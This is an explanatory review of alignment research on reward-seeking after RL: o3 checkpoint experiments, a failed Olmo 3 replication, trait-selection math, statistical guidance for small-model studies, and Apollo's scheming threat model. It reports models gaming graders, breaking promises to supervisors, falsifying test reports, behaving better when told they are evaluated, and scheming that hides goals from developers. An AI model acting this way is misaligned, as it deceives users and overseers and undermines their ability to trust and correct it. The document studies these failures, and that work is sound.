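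The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, taken from a run that trained it for ability, without safety training. They tested three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of programming tasks. The documents set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership or against an invented European law. In all three cases, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during RL. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs that didn't include the grader. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair.

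They then tested honesty in the same way. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
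| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | About 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | About 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues prefer log-odds, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], for their main measurements because a percentage already close to 0 or 100 can't get much closer. The late checkpoint sides with the grader much more on either scale. Its 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this. It became honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

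*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, includes an example that needed no special training. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original GPT-OSS did. They also tested two reward-hacking models from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Training to hack had raised GPT-OSS 120B's average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points,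 but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

These results help explain Yudelson and Ivanov's, which came from the same two starting models. Their models also sought reward more after training but didn't seem malicious. Those two findings are compatible, because a model that wants to please graders has good reason to behave well in an alignment test. Golechha and colleagues found weak evidence of this in a reward-hacking version of Olmo 32B. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. The differences were small and the study tested only two models, but it suggests that near-zero scores on misalignment tests shouldn't be too reassuring.

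### The failed replication on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The project was part of ARENA, a training course in alignment research. The effect did not replicate, and vigji's answer to the question in the title was "No".

The most obvious explanation is the amount of RL. Højmark and colleagues saw only a small gap on the honesty test at their early checkpoint, and even that model had already been through some RL. If Olmo's RLVR corresponds to an early part of the o3 run, its effect might be too small to measure. The kind of RL may matter too. A model gains more from thinking about its grader when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for, as it did for Redwood's reward hackers. Most of Olmo's rewards came from checking whether its answers were correct,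 which may have given it little reason to distinguish the grader's criteria from the user's request.

Limited ability could also hide reward-seeking. To show a gap, a model must recall the documents while working on something else and recognize that they apply. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that even much stronger models could state the new facts when asked but often failed to use them in a task. Greater ability doesn't guarantee a gap either. The original Kimi K2.5 is far larger than Olmo 3, but its average gap was only 2 points, possibly because the documents described OpenAI's grader, which Kimi had no particular reason to regard as its own. Any replication on another developer's model has to deal with this problem.

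The models also differ in safety training. The o3 checkpoints had none, whereas Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data included thousands of safety prompts, which could have made Olmo less willing to side with a grader against other people. But this data came before RLVR, so both models being compared had trained on it. Safety training could therefore explain a small gap in both models more easily than the lack of any increase between them, unless it also made Olmo more resistant to the effects of RLVR.

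The last possibility is that the measurement didn't work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model might mean only that the setup was poor. The best check would be to apply vigji's documents to an Olmo model that is known to seek reward. Someone could train one to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with GPT-OSS. Golechha and colleagues' hacking versions of Olmo are also public and would be quicker to test, though a model can hack without seeking reward. If the method finds a large gap in a known reward-seeker and still none after ordinary RLVR, the null result would be convincing. vigji has published the code, documents and test outputs, so this wouldn't take much work.

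For now, the result is a reason not to assume that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it provides little evidence about whether the o3 result is correct. The o3 result is also limited because it comes from one RL run of one model, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it.

### Measuring what makes a trait spread

All of these studies compare models before and after RL, which shows whether a trait spread but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo has tested it on several RL pipelines. The aim is to explain misalignment with measurements instead of arguments, so that developers can correct the pressure responsible.

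*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach using the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its standard form, with *w* scaled to average 1, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

In RL, *z* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *w* is how much training multiplies that answer's weight. The first term is selection. Suppose half of a model's answers admit to a hack, and an update multiplies the weight of those answers by 0.9 and of the others by 1.1. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, so selection reduces the share of admissions from 50% to 45%. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself, such as a change in how an internal feature responds to the same text after the update.

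The study used the equation to track internal features of a model during RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Initially, one feature was more active in correct answers, one in wrong answers, and one was neutral. Each feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, but the size and course of the change varied. Incidental habits can spread this way. The correlation can also change during training, so measuring it at the start doesn't reliably predict the end of a long run.

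Hidden hacking would be a good test for both approaches because UK AISI has already proposed that it arises when the reward favours the hack and the KL penalty discourages the model from admitting it. UK AISI has also released the rollouts from its follow-up experiments, so other researchers can calculate how much the reward and the KL penalty each contributed at each stage of training.

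## Judging whether a small-scale result will hold at larger scale

Suppose a paper reports that a new set of SFT examples doubles how often a 1B model claims to have run tests that it never ran, from 2% of answers to 4%. The paper then suggests that deployed coding assistants pick up the habit in the same way. A reviewer could examine that suggestion in six steps:

1. Check that every model in the study is able to show the behaviour.
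2. Repeat the experiment at three or more sizes.
3. Repeat it in a second model family.
4. Match the training stage and the amount of RL to the models that the claim is about.
5. Fit a trend to the smaller models, use it to predict the result in a larger one, and test the prediction.
6. State whether the evidence shows transfer to larger models, to other families or to production models.

None of the studies described so far completes all six. They can still be useful, but their claims should be correspondingly narrower.

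### The capability floor

A model that is not capable enough to show the behaviour under study can look well behaved. Exfil Offer, a misalignment test from Anthropic's reward-hacking study, requires the model to decipher ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, before it can misbehave. Most open models therefore scored 0% for misalignment, and Golechha and colleagues dropped the test.

A model that lacks an ability can also appear to behave badly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The paper scored safety from 0 to 1 and used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near zero might mean that the model lacked an ability the safe answer required. A score above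 0.9 left little to fix.

A more direct check is to instruct each model to produce the behaviour. If the 1B model can't write a believable false test report even when told to, its low rate of false reports is not evidence about its honesty. Passing this check may not be enough, because noticing an opportunity to cheat can be harder than following an instruction to cheat.

### Sizes, families and training stages

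A straight line fits any two points, so checking whether a trend is steady takes at least three model sizes, and they should be far apart. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect of insecure code only above 200 billion parameters, so three sizes between 4 and 30 billion would have missed it. They also found that models with better alignment scores at the start lost more (*r* = −0.60), even after accounting for size. A reviewer should therefore ask for each model's score before and after the experiment.

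Poorly chosen training settings can cause differences between small and large models that look like effects of size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models of 4M to 268M parameters with many randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates. At 4M, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. A small model trained with default settings is therefore more likely than a large one to fall well short of its best achievable loss. Tuning each size separately addresses this problem and takes little compute for the small models. This evidence comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning may be less sensitive to the choice of settings.

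The second family should have different pretraining data, since random rewards helped some Qwen models but did little for Llama. The training stage matters too. Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's RL findings on Olmo 3 are hard to interpret, largely because the models had different amounts of safety training and RL. The number of steps is a poor measure of how much RL a model has had, because one step may use 64 answers in one study and 1,000 in another. Researchers should also report how many answers they scored, how far the model moved from its starting point, and how often the reward favoured the behaviour.

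### What a fitted trend can predict

Ai2 fitted a line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, plotted against the logarithm of their size. The line predicted the 2.7B model's average, 56.5, to within 0.3 points. This is a good result, but it doesn't extrapolate far, because the largest model used in the fit, at 1.4B, is already about half the size. The average rises by about 29 points for each tenfold increase in size, so the line would pass 100% at around 80B, and the actual trend must flatten before then. Because Ai2 also trains larger models on more text, the line can't show the effect of size alone.

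Researchers often need to know only which of two options is better. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models identify the better pretraining dataset for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B, and three seeds, although most of the repeat runs below 1B stopped early. For each pair of datasets, A and B, they compared the order predicted by the small models with the order at 1B, averaged over the three seeds:

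decision accuracy = number of pairs with sign(*ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B) = sign(*y*_A − *y*_B) / number of pairs

Here *ŷ* is the predicted score and *y* is the score at 1B parameters. The 25 datasets make 300 pairs. The scores of 150M-parameter models predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training these models took about 2% of the compute of the 1B models. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to scores from several model sizes, but none was more accurate for the same compute.

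The measure treats all mistakes alike, so choosing a dataset that is worse by a tenth of a point counts as much as choosing one that is worse by ten points. Accuracy also varied a lot between benchmarks. Results from very small models were enough to rank datasets by their effect on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guessing until they were based on partly trained 1B models.

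When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, decision accuracy passed 80% on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target compute. The same technique could be useful for alignment research, because the probability a model assigns to a false test report may start to rise long before the model writes one.

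Predictions for single tasks are much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict, or showed no trend. The shape of the trend could also depend on the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ appeared to have no trend when the models covered too narrow a range of losses, so a flat line is weak evidence of no effect unless the models' losses vary enough.

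A benchmark average can rise smoothly with scale even when scores on individual tasks jump. If a model's score on one of 50 equally weighted tasks jumps from 0% to 50%, the average rises by only one point. A rare behaviour is at least as hard to predict as a single task, and the benchmark may not include it. Ability benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas alignment research is often about what it does when it has a choice. A more capable model could falsely report passing tests more often, because it can write more convincing reports, or less often, because it can pass the tests honestly.

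Even a good fit becomes unreliable far from the data. In their later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues made independent fits, each based on 128 runs at four sizes up to 34M. The fits agreed near those sizes but diverged at much larger ones. Their comparison of two transformer designs had the same problem. One design stayed ahead at every size if they assumed that both would eventually reach the same minimum loss, but the other eventually overtook it if they let the minimum differ. Neither fit is enough to determine which design is better at sizes far beyond those tested.

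Lourie and colleagues also warn that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes when the training data changes, as it does in most alignment experiments. DataDecide is more encouraging, but its small-scale results still favored the wrong dataset in one comparison out of five, and its largest models had only a billion parameters. The safest use of a trend is to predict the result for one larger model left out of the fit, and to publish the prediction before testing that model.

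### How many answers and how many runs

The hypothetical paper reports a rise from 2% to 4%. To tell two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version of the model must give about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent answers. For 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

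| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | About 80 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | About 11,700 |
| 50% and 52% | About 9,800 |

The last row shows why *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise. If both versions answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question, which usually reduces the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this case.

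A fix can make a model worse even if a test finds no significant difference. Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that significantly reduced a model's abilities, but their test of instruction following had only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported fixes passed, yet scores fell for every one. The fixes probably did some damage, because if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times.

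When a behaviour is very rare, a count of zero still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model gives 1,000 independent answers and none contains a false test report, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false reports in a million answers.

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than answers to different prompts. Bharadwaj and Kirk collected eight answers to each of 444 prompts, or 3,552 in all. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.3 (an invented figure), each answer would count as 1 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 0.32, of an independent one. The whole set would then be equivalent to about 1,150 independent answers.

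More answers can't replace more seeds either. Suppose that retraining with a new seed changes a model's true rate by a standard deviation *σ* of 1 percentage point (also invented). With *s* runs of each version and *N* answers per version in total, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[2 × (*σ*²/*s* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)]

where *p* is the average rate, here 3%. With one run of each version and 1,140 answers from each, this comes to 1.6 points, so the reported 2-point rise could easily be chance. Ten times as many answers would reduce it only to 1.4 points. Dividing the original 1,140 answers among five runs would reduce it to 0.95.

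### Fixes that worked on larger models

The study by Chen and colleagues is a useful example for step 6 because it tested its fixes on larger models and applied the same general approach to a production model. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The experiments on two of the ten failures, social bias and concealing uncertainty, used Olmo 3 7B.

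It was important that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, because a gain on one test may not carry over to similar ones. When they worked on a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes), their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two similar tests they had not optimized for, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

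The researchers then repeated one leading method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For all ten failures, the larger model also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the methods transfer across size, although one larger model per failure is too few to show a trend.

Agents also reduced ten failures at the same time in GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, and the released model scored 72%. Because these were new searches on the larger models, they show that the search process can work on a production model, but not that a fix discovered in a 2B model would work there. The study also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive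 RL on other tasks.

### Choosing a model organism

Biologists who study a disease in mice can later check their findings in people. Alignment researchers often can't do the equivalent, because the dangerous models that concern them don't exist yet. Golechha and colleagues therefore suggest judging a model organism by four criteria:

- The behaviour is likely to occur in real models.
- It would be catastrophic if it did.
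- The organism acquired it through a plausible training story, meaning a process that could also produce it in a future model.
- The organism takes little effort to build.

Similarity in training is the main reason to expect a result to transfer. If the model organism and the future model acquire a fault in roughly the same way, the fault should have a roughly similar form inside both, and a fix for one has a better chance of working on the other. But a more realistic training process usually takes more work.

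Golechha and colleagues trained their reward-hacking models on documents about reward hacking. Such documents could easily end up in a company's pretraining data, so the basic scenario is plausible. To save effort, however, the researchers did not mix in ordinary text, skipped DPO, and used three exploits that a model could memorize. Their models are good for testing ideas quickly but less reliable for predicting how often a company's model would become misaligned.

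The model that gives false test reports does well on likelihood and effort. The explanation of how training could produce this behaviour depends on whether real SFT data contains similar reports, which a researcher can check in Olmo 3's public data. The behaviour is not catastrophic in itself, so the paper would also need to explain why it matters. One reason may be that people rely on such reports when AI agents do safety research.

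### Small open suites or access to frontier training

Supporters of small open suites point out that establishing a cause requires retraining, preferably with several seeds, and that even a company with full access to its own frontier model is unlikely to repeat the training run five times. Small models are easier to retrain repeatedly. According to Lourie and colleagues, one run at 1B parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M if training data grows in proportion to model size. Ai2 argues that in fully open systems, causes can be "experimentally isolated rather than guessed at after the fact," as in Goodfire's work on refusals.

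Open suites also let other people check results. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study by Arb Research and several universities that used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Nobody could have shown this from a closed model's answers. On this view, researchers can learn more from a small model they can retrain than from a large one they can only query.

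The opposing view is that small models can't produce the failures that matter most. The strongest example is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a longer version of Apollo Research's argument, considers long-horizon RL the most plausible source of scheming. In this account, a model trained on long tasks learns to pursue goals of its own. On some tasks it would get less reward if it pursued them openly, so it tries behaving as the developer wants for strategic reasons, and training reinforces this. At first the model writes down some of this reasoning, but later it no longer needs to, and the finished model looks well behaved.

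If that is right, testing only the final model could miss the problem, and so could any study of a suite whose models never had enough ability or RL to develop it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) asks companies to give outsiders several kinds of access:

| Access | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | Whether a warning sign appeared and then disappeared |
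| SFT data, RL tasks and rollouts | Whether training actually rewarded the behaviour |
| A record of the developer's decisions | Whether repeated fixes taught the model to hide the signs |

The last kind of access covers the repeated fixes a developer makes to a model, which ordinary experiments on open suites leave out. A developer who sees alarming reasoning may add examples of better-looking reasoning and continue training. Each fix may be sensible, but enough of them in effect train the model to make its reasoning look good. *Third-party model access* uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models available to a company's staff and those available to outside safety researchers.

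The longer version of the argument includes an estimate, based on judgement rather than measurement, of a more than about 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in practice, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself.

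Small suites are the better place to start studying memorization and many effects of SFT, because the behaviour already appears in them and researchers can change the training data. The argument for access to frontier models is stronger for scheming and anything else that needs long RL in a capable model. But with access to checkpoints alone, outsiders could learn only when a behaviour changed, not why.

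One of Apollo's proposals would combine the two approaches. A company would choose two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently and give outside researchers only the training data used between them. The researchers could look for a likely cause in that data, add something similar to Olmo 3's training, and compare the result with an unmodified branch. If Olmo 3's behavior changed in the same way, that would support their explanation. If it didn't change, Olmo 3 might be below the capability floor, and the company would have to run the same comparison on its own model.
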